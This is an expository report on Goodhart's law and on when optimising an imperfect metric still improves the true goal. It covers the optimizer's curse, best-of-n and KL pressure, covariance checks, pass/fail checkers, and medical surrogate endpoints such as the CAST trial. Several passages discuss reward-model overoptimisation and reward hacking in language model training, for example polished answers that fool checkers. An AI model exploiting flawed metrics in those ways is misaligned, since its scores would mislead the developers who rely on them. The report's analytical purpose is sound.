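# When optimising an imperfect metric still improves the goal it measures

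## What it means for optimising a metric to help or hurt

People often make decisions using numbers that only approximate what they want. Universities judge researchers partly by citation counts, schools admit pupils on test scores, and developers train language models on scores that predict human approval. Goodhart's law is the claim that such numbers stop being good measures once people aim at them. Whether this happens depends on how the number differs from the goal and how hard people optimise it.

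Take an editor who needs one article and has several drafts to choose from. Each draft has some real quality, which the editor could establish only by asking a large number of people to read it carefully. Instead one reader skims every draft and gives it a score, and the editor prints the draft with the highest score. The real quality is the goal, G. The score is the metric, M. The error is whatever separates the two, so that for every draft

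M = G + error.

The error may be random (the reader was tired that morning) or systematic (the reader overrates long drafts). A draft can get the highest score because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and the editor cannot tell which from the score alone.

### An overstated score and a worse result

When you choose the option with the highest score, that score is nearly always too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that came out too high by chance. In the paper's simplest example, three alternatives are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate then averages 0.85. Anyone who trusts it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average, but the choice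 does no harm because the other two alternatives are also worth zero.

Optimising a metric can lead to good choices even when the metric overstates the value of the chosen option. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports both the expected disappointment and the chance of picking the best of the three options. When the true values are 1.0 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chance of picking the best option is 73%, compared with 33% for a random pick. When they are 2.0 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and the chance is 92%.

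Regret is a different quantity: the loss from not having chosen the best option. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) relates it to the overstatement with a simple identity. Suppose two drafts have real qualities of 6 and 5, and the reader scores them 5.5 and 7. The editor prints the weaker draft. Its score exceeds its own quality by 2 and the better draft's quality by 1, and the regret is the difference, 1. Regret depends only on which option wins, so correcting the winner's score afterwards doesn't reduce it. Smith and Winkler's remedy for disappointment is to move each estimate towards what was expected beforehand. If prior expectations and the reliability of the scores are the same for every draft, this corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking, and therefore the regret, unchanged.

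Optimisation helps if the selected options have a higher average G than a baseline, and hurts if they have a lower one. The natural baseline is the average of G under the base distribution, meaning the distribution of options before anyone selects among them. For the editor, this is the expected quality of a draft picked at random. For a language model, it is the average quality of the untuned model's outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) follows the same convention, shifting its scores so that the initial model averages zero. An editor who regularly picks the second-best of ten drafts has some regret every time, but still does much better than by picking at random.

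### Four outcomes as pressure grows

The editor can apply more optimisation pressure by commissioning more drafts and still printing only one. As the pressure grows, the average goal value of the selected options can keep rising, level off above the baseline, rise and then fall back to the baseline, or end up below it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found all four outcomes in the simple model M = G + error. Which one occurs depends mainly on how common very large errors are.

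Different papers use the same names for these outcomes to mean different things. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use "catastrophic Goodhart" for optimisation that leaves the goal no better than at the start. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) sort outcomes by how close the goal comes to its highest or lowest possible value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly sort them by the correlation between M and G among the top scorers.

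| As pressure grows, the average goal | Names in use |
|---|---|
| keeps rising towards its maximum | "no Goodhart" or "benign" (Majka and El-Mhamdi) |
| levels off above the baseline | "weak" (El-Mhamdi and Hoang; Majka and El-Mhamdi) |
| falls back to the baseline | "strong" (El-Mhamdi and Hoang); "catastrophic" (Kwa and colleagues) |
| falls below the baseline | "strong", if the goal goes to its minimum (Majka and El-Mhamdi); "infinite", if it falls without limit (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) |

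All four describe the far end of the curve, and few people optimise that far. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, the goal climbs well above its starting level before returning to it, so someone who stopped early would keep a real gain. Overoptimisation is the stretch in which the metric still rises while the goal falls. Whether a metric is safe to optimise therefore depends on how hard one optimises it.

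### Three models of optimisation, and a measure of pressure

The simplest model of optimising a metric is to keep every option that scores at or above a threshold and discard the rest. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses this model, with a regulator who permits only states of the world where the metric M is at least some value c. The threshold can also be stated as the share of options kept, such as the top 1%.

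The editor is using best-of-n, which means drawing n options from the base distribution and keeping the one with the highest metric. Developers apply it to language models by generating n answers and keeping the one that a scoring model rates highest. OpenAI reports in a post that even n = 4 significantly raised human preference ratings for WebGPT, its question-answering model that browses the web. Best-of-n can return only what the base distribution already produces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) concludes from this that the chance of hitting a rare flaw in the metric depends on how often the base model produces an answer that exploits the flaw and on the number of draws. If one answer in a thousand exploits the flaw, four draws include such an answer about 0.4% of the time and 64 draws about 6%.

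The remaining model keeps every option, but multiplies each one's original probability by exp(βM) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0, the probabilities don't change. At β = 1, if one answer scores two points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of about 7.4.

All three methods shift the distribution of options, and KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far. With Q as the base distribution and P as the optimised one,

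KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The divergence is the logarithm of how many times likelier each option has become, averaged over the options that the optimised process produces. It is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. If a threshold keeps only the top quarter of options, each surviving option becomes four times likelier, so the divergence is log 4, or 1.39 nats. If it keeps only the top 1%, the divergence is log 100, or 4.61 nats.

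For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.17 nats for n = 64. Growth is slow: reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and can overshoot badly. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, the better output can at most double its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula climbs without end. The formula is close to exact when the outputs are so varied that the same one seldom turns up twice among the n draws, which is a fair description of long text.

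Reweighting by exp(βM) is useful because it produces the distribution with the highest average M after subtracting a penalty of 1/β for each nat of KL divergence. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often include such a penalty, so *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the reweighted distribution as an idealised stand-in for that kind of training.

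The same KL divergence can improve quality by different amounts, depending on the optimisation method. If quality and error are independent and normal, each with mean zero and standard deviation one, a formula derived by Gao and colleagues implies that, on average, half of any score above the mean is quality and half is error. At a divergence of 3.17 nats, keeping the top 4.2% of drafts gives an average quality of 1.5, best-of-64 gives 1.7, and reweighting with β = 1.8 gives 1.8. In each case the average score is twice the average quality, so the metric heavily overstates the improvement, but the improvement is still large. The differences between methods are modest here but can be much larger in practice. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods, since a model can change in ways unrelated to quality. For example, a model that switched from American to British spelling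 would show a sizeable divergence with no change in quality.

### What Goodhart and Strathern said

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities try to use it to control something. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar who had restated Goodhart's point the year before.

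Neither Goodhart's sentence nor Strathern's specifies how much pressure is too much, though Goodhart's is qualified by "tend to". Both describe what happens to the measure, not whether the goal gets better or worse. A measure can become less informative while the goal improves, so Strathern's sentence can be true even when optimising the metric is the right thing to do. In the example with equal parts quality and luck, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all drafts but only 0.30 among the top 1% by score. The score is then a poor guide to which of those top drafts is better, yet their average quality is 1.9 standard deviations above the baseline. With stronger selection, the correlation approaches zero while average quality keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign", and they proved that it also happens when the goal and the error are normally distributed and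 correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant identified four mechanisms that often occur together behind the adage. For this report, the relevant difference between them is how each affects the error.

The editor's problem is selection for noise, called regressional. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates it with basketball. Height helps, but a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who is 6′3″ in the example. Selection doesn't change any option's error, but it favours options with positive errors, so an error that averages zero over everyone is positive on average among the winners. This happens with every inexact metric. If the noise is independent and normal, though, the goal must still rise whenever the metric does. So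 when Gao and colleagues optimised against a learned scoring model and saw the goal start to fall, they inferred that the noise was of another kind or that something besides noise was responsible.

The extremal mechanism operates when optimisation pushes a metric beyond the range where anyone checked it. An error that was small within that range then becomes large and one-sided. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so a relationship between measured speed and storm damage that held in ordinary weather no longer holds at the highest speeds. A straight line fitted to a curve fails in the same way beyond the fitted range.

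Both of these can arise from choosing among existing options, but causal failure requires someone to intervene. A teacher who alters grades raises M without changing learning, which adds the whole increase to the error. Milder cases are more common. For example, when a teacher drills general test-taking technique, scores rise but track other abilities less closely than before. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the overall result need not be worse than doing nothing. A drastic intervention may just achieve less than a moderate one.

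In the adversarial mechanism, other people adapt to the metric for their own purposes. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Because people create the error in response to the reward, it doesn't appear in data from before the reward existed. Even a metric that tracked the goal perfectly in past data can therefore fail in this way.

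## Checking that a small push on the metric helps

Before optimising a metric hard, one can check whether optimising it a little would help. This requires measuring both the metric and the goal for a sample of options from the base distribution. The editor could take fifty drafts, let the usual reader skim and score them, and then pay a large number of people to read the same fifty carefully. Doing this for every draft would cost too much, but doing it once gives an estimate of the covariance between score and quality. A small push on the score raises average quality if the covariance is positive and lowers it if the covariance is negative.

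### How fast the goal changes

The rule is exact for the method that multiplies each option's probability by exp(βM). With Q as the base distribution, the average goal at a given β is

E_β[G] = Σ Q(x) G(x) exp(βM(x)) / Σ Q(x) exp(βM(x)).

Differentiating exp(βM(x)) with respect to β brings down a factor of M(x), in the numerator and in the denominator. The quotient rule then gives

dE_β[G]/dβ = E_β[GM] − E_β[G] E_β[M] = Cov_β(G, M).

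The subscript means the averages use the reweighted probabilities, so the covariance changes as β grows. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives a short proof of the identity. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find the pressure at which the goal peaks, where the covariance must be zero.

Putting M in place of G shows that the average metric rises at a rate of Var_β(M), which is never negative. A rising metric is therefore no evidence that the goal is rising too. For each unit that the metric gains at first, the goal gains Cov(G, M)/Var(M), which is the slope of the regression line that predicts quality from score. And since M = G + error,

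Cov(G, M) = Var(G) + Cov(G, error).

The first push helps unless better options have lower errors, by enough to outweigh the variation in the goal itself.

Other methods need a slightly different covariance. If a method changes each option's probability from Q(x) to P(x), let w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). The average goal changes by exactly Cov(G, w) under the base distribution Q, however large the change. For best-of-2, w is twice the option's percentile rank (as a fraction from 0 to 1), so the gain is twice the covariance between quality and rank. A few extreme scores can make this covariance differ in sign from the covariance between quality and score, so an editor who plans to use best-of-n should use ranks rather than scores in this check.

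### Why a high correlation vouches only for the first step

Suppose half of the drafts are dull, with a quality and a score of 0, and nearly all the others are good, with a quality and a score of 1. One draft in a thousand is a fabricated story that reads brilliantly. It scores 5, but its quality is −5 because the magazine would have to retract it. Across all drafts, the correlation between score and quality is 0.82, and average quality is 0.49.

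Reweighting by exp(βM) at first raises average quality, which peaks at 0.57 when β is about 0.5. Average quality drops to 0.31 by β = 1, well below the baseline, and to −4.1 by β = 2. The shift at β = 1 is only 0.35 nats, less than the 0.64 that the usual formula gives for best-of-4. The problem is also easy to miss, because an editor who checks a hundred drafts has a 90% chance of seeing no fabricated story, in which case score and quality agree perfectly.

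The early correlation describes the drafts before reweighting. After some reweighting, good drafts have largely displaced dull ones and fabricated stories have become more common, so the effect of the next step depends on a covariance that the editor has not measured. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes an optimised driving policy that leaves cars standing on on-ramps indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation observed in ordinary driving carried almost no information about it. The check stays current if the goal is measured again, on a fresh sample from the optimised distribution, each time the optimisation pressure goes up.

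Khalaf and colleagues list four shapes that the goal's curve can take: rising throughout, falling throughout, rising and then falling, or falling and then rising. Their theorem that the curve turns at most once is too strong as stated. In one counterexample, the metric is a draft's percentile rank, from 0 to 1, and quality is 1 for drafts between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for the top 1%, and 0 for the rest. Average quality starts at 0.41, rises to 0.58 at β = 4, drops to 0.31 at β = 30, and then climbs towards 1. A goal that has started to fall may therefore recover and later fall again.

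If the error is independent of the goal, a first step that helps does guarantee that later steps won't hurt. In this important case, the factor exp(βM) splits into exp(βG) times exp(β × error), so the goal and the error remain independent after reweighting. The covariance is then the variance of G under the current distribution, so the goal can't fall at any β. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives a closely related result for a reward that mixes true quality with a spurious feature. The spurious part adds an extra factor to the reweighting, which depends on how the feature varies with quality. If the two are unrelated, the factor is constant and drops out. The independence argument requires exp(β × error) to have a finite average, which rules out heavy-tailed errors. It also doesn't cover the fabricated stories, where the large error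 occurs only in drafts of very low quality.

### When goal and error are normally distributed

The normal case allows for dependence and still gives a simple answer. Let G and the error be jointly normal with mean zero, with variance a for the goal, variance b for the error, and covariance c between them. The metric then has variance a + b + 2c, and its covariance with the goal is a + c. The expected goal among options with metric value m is

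E[G | M = m] = m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

A higher score therefore predicts a better option whenever a + c is greater than zero. Reweighting a joint normal distribution by exp(βM) shifts the averages but not the variances or the covariance, so the slope is the same at every level of pressure. In this case, a correlation measured at the start is enough to tell whether optimising the metric will improve the goal.

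In best-of-100 selection, a perfect metric would find a draft that is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, because that is the average maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. In the earlier case of equal parts quality and luck (a = b = 1 and c = 0), the winning score averages 3.55 and the winner's real quality averages 1.77, which is 71% of the gain from a perfect metric. In the normally distributed case, this share always equals the correlation between score and quality. Even with a correlation of 0.3, the gain would be 0.75 standard deviations, which is more than a perfect metric would achieve with two drafts but less than with three.

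The sign of c matters more than the amount of noise. All three cases below have a metric variance of 2, so they produce exactly the same distribution of scores:

| Goal variance a | Error variance b | Covariance c | Goal per unit of metric | Measured gain, best-of-100 | Real gain, best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.25 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 3.55 | −0.89 |

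In the second row, the reader is cautious and scores good drafts too low and poor drafts too high, so the score understates the gain. In the third row, the reader likes exaggeration, and weak drafts exaggerate more. Each extra point of quality lowers the expected error by 1.5 points, so better drafts get lower scores on average. Selecting for high scores then lowers quality at every level of pressure, even though the goal and the error are both normally distributed and therefore light-tailed.

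The editor can't distinguish these cases using the scores alone, but reading fifty drafts carefully would usually be enough. In the third case, the true correlation is −0.35, and an estimate from fifty drafts has a standard error of about 0.12.

Majka and El-Mhamdi derived the same coefficient for selection above a high threshold. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which is enough to make a + c positive, because a covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, and that product is less than a when b is less than a. The assumption isn't necessary, though. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = 0, the error varies far more than the goal, and each extra unit of the metric still brings a fifth of a unit of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi also conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the outcome when both tails are light. The third row shows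 that this conclusion relies on their assumption about the variances.

### When no error can be large

A limit on the size of the errors also limits how much worse the top-scoring draft can be than the best one, without any assumption about independence or the shape of the distribution. Suppose the reader's score never differs from a draft's quality by more than ε. The top-scoring draft's quality is then at least its score minus ε. Its score is at least the best draft's score, which is at least the best draft's quality minus ε. So the top-scoring draft is at most 2ε worse than the best draft.

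The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of drafts. Similarly, if no score is off by more than ε and optimisation raises the average metric by more than 2ε, the average goal must have risen too. For instance, if no score is off by more than half a point, any increase of more than one point in the average score includes some real improvement.

A bias shared by every draft causes no loss. If the reader overrates every draft by between 3 and 4 points, then ε is 4, but the editor can lose at most 1 point, the difference between the largest and smallest error.

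The rule is hard to apply because ε must limit the error on any draft. With the fabricated stories, the average size of the error is only 0.01, because 999 scores in a thousand are exactly right. But the largest error is 10, so the rule only limits the loss to 20, on a scale that runs from −5 to 1. We can't find ε from a sample of past errors, because the sample may not include the draft with the largest error. We have to work it out from how the metric is calculated. For example, rounding to the nearest whole number can't change a score by more than half a point.

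### Pass/fail tests

Many metrics only have two values. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a product meets a standard or doesn't. Such a test can make two kinds of mistake: it can pass a bad option (a false positive) or fail a good one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of the automatic checkers that developers use to train language models, give the relation between verdict and truth. If FP is the share of bad options that pass, FN is the share of good options that fail, and these rates are the same for all options, then

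chance of passing = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × truth,

where truth is 1 for a good option and 0 for a bad one. Good options pass more often than bad ones exactly when FP + FN is less than 1.

Keeping only the answers that pass a test raises the share of correct answers if the test's two error rates, the fraction of wrong answers it passes and the fraction of correct answers it fails, add up to less than 1. This condition is easy to meet. Suppose 30% of answers are correct, and the test passes 20% of the wrong ones and fails 30% of the correct ones. Out of 100 answers, 21 correct and 14 wrong ones pass, so the share of correct answers rises from 30% to 60%. If the test instead passed 60% of the wrong answers and failed half of the correct ones, only 26% of the passes would be correct, which is worse than choosing at random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the same sum determines the direction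 of learning when developers train a model on a noisy pass/fail reward. The model improves if the sum is below 1, receives no useful signal at exactly 1, and learns the wrong thing above 1.

The condition can fail badly when the error rates differ between kinds of option. Suppose there are two styles of answer, and the test is easily fooled by one of them:

| Style | Share of answers | Correct | Wrong answers that pass | Correct answers that fail | Pass rate |
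|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Polished | 20% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 91% |

The test passes 31% of wrong answers and fails 5% of correct ones. These two error rates add up to far less than 100% overall, and to less than 100% within each style. Keeping only the answers that pass raises the share of correct answers from 42% to 69%. But if a writer notices that polished answers pass more often and switches to them completely, the pass rate rises from 58% to 91% and the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 10%. Filtering hardly helps after that, because only 11% of the polished answers that pass are correct.

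If the error rates are uniform, a style with more correct answers always has a higher pass rate, but if they vary, a high false-positive rate can raise a style's pass rate more than correct answers do. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives a formula for this in the common practice of training a model to imitate only its successful attempts. Exact imitation never lowers the success rate when a true test of success selects the attempts. When a stand-in test selects them, the immediate gain in true success, as a fraction of the gain from the true test, is the product of two numbers. The first is the ratio of how much the chance of passing varies between the available actions to how much the chance of true success varies, each relative to its own average. The second is the correlation between those two chances. A stand-in that separates actions more sharply than the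 true test can therefore produce a larger gain, but if the correlation is negative, as it is between the two styles, true success falls.

Error rates vary in practice. Gupta and Joshi report a checker that rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. In training experiments with deliberately flawed checkers, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that the overall error rate was not enough to predict the outcome.

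### Errors that keep the scores in order

An editor who can't put a limit on the errors may still know something about the shape of their distribution. A density is log-concave if the curve of its logarithm never bends upwards, as with the normal, uniform, exponential and logistic distributions. If the error has a log-concave density and is independent of the goal, the expected value of the goal never falls as the score rises.

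The statistician Bradley Efron proved the underlying theorem in 1965 for sums of independent log-concave quantities. *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (Saumard and Wellner, 2014) contains a short proof of the case that matters here, and the editor's drafts illustrate its main step. Among drafts with the same score m, the better ones have smaller errors, because quality and error add up to the score. To reach a slightly higher score, a draft of any given quality needs a slightly larger error, which may be more or less likely depending on how the error density changes at that point. If the density is log-concave, the proportional drop in likelihood is at least as steep for large errors as for small ones. Low-quality drafts need the larger errors, so their share of the drafts at the higher score falls or stays the same, and expected quality rises or stays the same.

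That step doesn't depend on how quality is distributed. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed that a higher signal is good news whatever one believed beforehand, provided that the likelihood of a good state relative to a bad one rises with the signal. This condition holds when the error is independent and has a log-concave density.

If the expected value of the goal never falls as the score rises, then thresholds, best-of-n and reweighting cannot lower the goal's average, however strong the pressure, because they all move probability towards higher scores. A positive correlation doesn't guarantee this. The average can still stop improving, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and measured with an exponentially distributed error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected value of the goal levels off at 0.90 once the score passes 1,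 and higher scores give no further information about the goal.

A small push can do harm if either part of the condition fails. In the harmful case in the table of normal distributions, the error was log-concave but depended on the goal. Harm can also occur when the error is independent of the goal but not log-concave. Suppose quality averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the score equals quality except that a glitch adds ten points to one score in ten, at random. A draft with a score of 9 is almost certainly a very good one, with an expected quality of 8.9. A draft with a score of 12 is probably a mediocre one that gained ten points from the glitch, and its expected quality is 2.6. Raising the cut-off from 6 to 12 lowers the average quality of the drafts kept from 6.7 to 5.3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (2017)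 gives examples of pairs that are neither independent nor log-concave and still keep the order.

### When some options are measured less accurately

So far every draft has had the same reader. In practice, some options come with much better evidence than others, and ranking by raw score then favours those with the worst evidence. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Several readers score half of the drafts, with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and a single hurried reader scores the other half, with an error of standard deviation 2. All errors are normally distributed. Although they average zero in both halves, more than 99% of the drafts in the top 1% by score come from the hurried reader's half, because those scores vary much more.

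The optimizer's curse becomes harmful here because unequal accuracy distorts the ranking itself. In this example, a draft with a score of 2 has an expected quality of 0.85, one with a score of 3 has 0.81, and one with a score of 4 has 0.84. A higher score is more likely to have come from the hurried reader, which cancels out the gain in expected quality it would otherwise imply. The mixture of the two readers' errors is not log-concave, even though each reader's errors are.

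The remedy from Smith and Winkler, shrinking each estimate towards prior expectations, now changes the ranking as well as the forecast. For normal quality and normal errors, the adjusted estimate is

prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (score − prior mean).

The fraction in brackets is 0.8 for the carefully read drafts and 0.2 for the hurriedly read ones. A score of 1.5 from a careful reading shrinks to 1.2, and a score of 3 from a hurried one shrinks to 0.6, so the draft with the lower raw score is the better choice. Over the whole pile, choosing the top 1% by adjusted score instead of raw score doubles their average quality from 1.1 to 2.2, and the editor doesn't have to reread anything.

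If the less accurately measured options are also worse on average, picking the highest scores can do harm. Russo illustrates this with 100 gambles that pay between 0 and 1. One pays 0.9 on average and varies little. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, with most results close to 0 or 1. Suppose a learner tries gambles at random and imitates any that earned more than a pass mark. At a pass mark of 0.8, the good gamble passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile one 30%, so imitation favours the good gamble. At a pass mark of 0.99, the good gamble passes only 1.5% of the time and the volatile one 6%, so the learner moves away from the best option and average winnings fall below what random choice would have earned. Judging each gamble by its average over many tries would avoid the problem.

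Shrinkage requires a reasonable estimate of how noisy each score is, and it can backfire if all scores are shrunk towards the same mean. Suppose the hurried reader handles all the submissions from new writers, who are on average better than the regulars. Because their scores are noisier, they would be pulled more strongly towards the average of the whole pile, which is too low for new writers. The editor should instead shrink each group's scores towards that group's own average, estimated from a small sample of its drafts that have been read carefully.

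## Testing the metric against past interventions

So far the editor has only chosen among existing drafts. Suppose the editor now tries to raise the scores by asking every writer for a livelier opening. Among the fifty carefully read drafts, those with lively openings may be better, but that could be because good writers tend to write lively openings. A weak writer who adds one may get a higher score for an article that is no better. To find out whether raising the metric helps, the editor needs to know what happened to quality when someone raised it in the past.

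### Drugs that improved the metric and raised deaths

After a heart attack, many patients have premature beats, extra contractions that start in the heart's lower chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that such irregular rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of dying from heart complications. Doctors expected that suppressing the beats would save lives. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them effectively, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved all three for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether they reduced deaths.

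The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the metric in patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six premature beats an hour. According to the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, doctors at the 27 centres first gave the drugs openly to find out which patients responded. They then randomly assigned the responders to a drug or a placebo, without doctors or patients knowing which. The drugs could therefore improve the metric for everyone in the drug groups.

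In April 1989 the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying. The final figures, after an average of ten months, were:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Moricizine stayed in the trial longer, but in a later phase 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest during their first two weeks on it, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't take it.

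Premature beats did correlate with death when patients' beats differed for natural reasons, but the correlation didn't carry over to differences caused by a drug.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical statisticians call a metric that stands in for a clinical outcome a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition: a test for whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. To make this usable, he turned it into a condition on the rate at which the true outcome occurs. Let x be the treatment, S(t) the patient's surrogate measurements up to time t, and λ the death rate at that time. Then

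λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t)).

Prentice required that, once we know a patient's surrogate measurements, knowing the treatment gives us no further information about the risk of death. The surrogate must also be informative about that risk.

The two heart drugs fail this test. If they had affected the death rate only by reducing premature beats, and fewer of these beats meant a lower risk of death, the drug groups would have had fewer deaths than the placebo groups.

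Prentice's own example shows how demanding the criterion is. Researchers wanted to judge breast cancer screening programmes by counting advanced cancers, which would be quicker than waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it hardly ever kill, but narrow enough that women who meet it face the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition helps with the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet.

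Whether a metric meets the criterion depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice thought that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs for high blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can raise a metric that is positively related to the goal and still worsen the outcome that is the goal. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and in 2013 Tyler VanderWeele traced it to three causes.

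An intervention can improve the metric but not the goal if it also has a harmful effect that bypasses the metric. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments. The treatments cut cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%.

Confounding, where something else affects both the metric and the goal, can also produce the paradox. Damaged heart muscle might cause both premature beats and deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would not reduce the risk of death. Confounding can also hide a harmful effect of the metric. Keen pupils do more homework and learn more, so hours of homework could predict learning even if extra compulsory hours tired pupils and made them learn less.

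The remaining cause is that the treatment improves the metric in some people while the metric affects the goal only in others. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in 60% of patients and raises it by 10 points in the other 40%, and lower pressure prevents strokes only in that 40%. The drug lowers average pressure by 2 points, and lower pressure prevents strokes on average, but the drug causes strokes because it raises pressure in the patients whose stroke risk depends on it.

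*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox for average effects. Write S for the metric and Y for the goal, with higher values better, and use the superscripts 1 and 0 for people with and without the treatment. The conditions, for all values of s and y, are:

- P(Y > y | S = s) doesn't fall as s rises, with or without the treatment;
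- P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s);
- P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s).

A treatment can't make the goal worse if it raises the metric overall, higher metric values go with better outcomes, and the treated group does at least as well as the untreated group at every value of the metric. To see why, we can turn the untreated group into the treated group in two steps. We first replace its metric values with the treated group's. This can't make the goal worse, because the new values are higher overall and higher values go with better outcomes. We then replace its relation between metric and goal with the treated group's. This can't make the goal worse either, because the treated group does at least as well at every value of the metric.

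A short trial can check whether the treatment raises the metric, and older data can show whether higher values go with better outcomes. The last condition is harder to check because it requires comparing the goal in treated and untreated people with the same metric value. Anyone who has those data has already measured the goal under the treatment and has little need for a surrogate. Statisticians are still working on conditions that are easier to check, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists several recent attempts. It also cites work by Ma and colleagues on how an improvement in the metric can hide harm to some individuals, even if the treatment helps on average.

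### Using an archive of experiments

Technology companies have a large number of past interventions to learn from, which drug regulators rarely have. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows users either the current version of a product or a changed one. The goal G is usually a slow outcome, such as whether users are still subscribed in six months, which the company calls the north star. The metric M is a faster proxy, such as visits in the first two weeks, which the company uses to decide whether to launch the change.

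*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) distinguishes observation-based from experiment-based ways of linking a short-term metric to a long-term goal. An observation-based method estimates how users' early behaviour predicts their later behaviour, then uses early behaviour in a new test to predict the long-run effect. This can work well. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports a check on 200 Netflix tests with 1,098 test arms, in which predictions from 14 days of data were 95% consistent with outcomes at 63 days, with 79% precision for launch decisions. But the method relies on the assumption that a change in early behaviour predicts the same later behaviour whatever caused it.

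A method based on past experiments needs less causal theory. For each experiment, an analyst estimates how the change affected the proxy and how it affected the north star. The correlation between these two effects across experiments shows whether changes that raised the proxy also tended to raise the north star. This is the covariance check from the previous section, applied to interventions instead of drafts. The north-star results already include any harmful side effects that bypassed the proxy.

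### Why shared noise makes a poor metric look good

Both estimates come from the same users, so they share some of the same luck. If chance puts more enthusiasts in the group that sees the new version, that group will click more and stay longer even if the change does nothing. Across many tests,

Cov(estimated effects) = Cov(true effects) + Cov(sampling errors).

The second term would produce a correlation even if every test compared two identical versions of the product.

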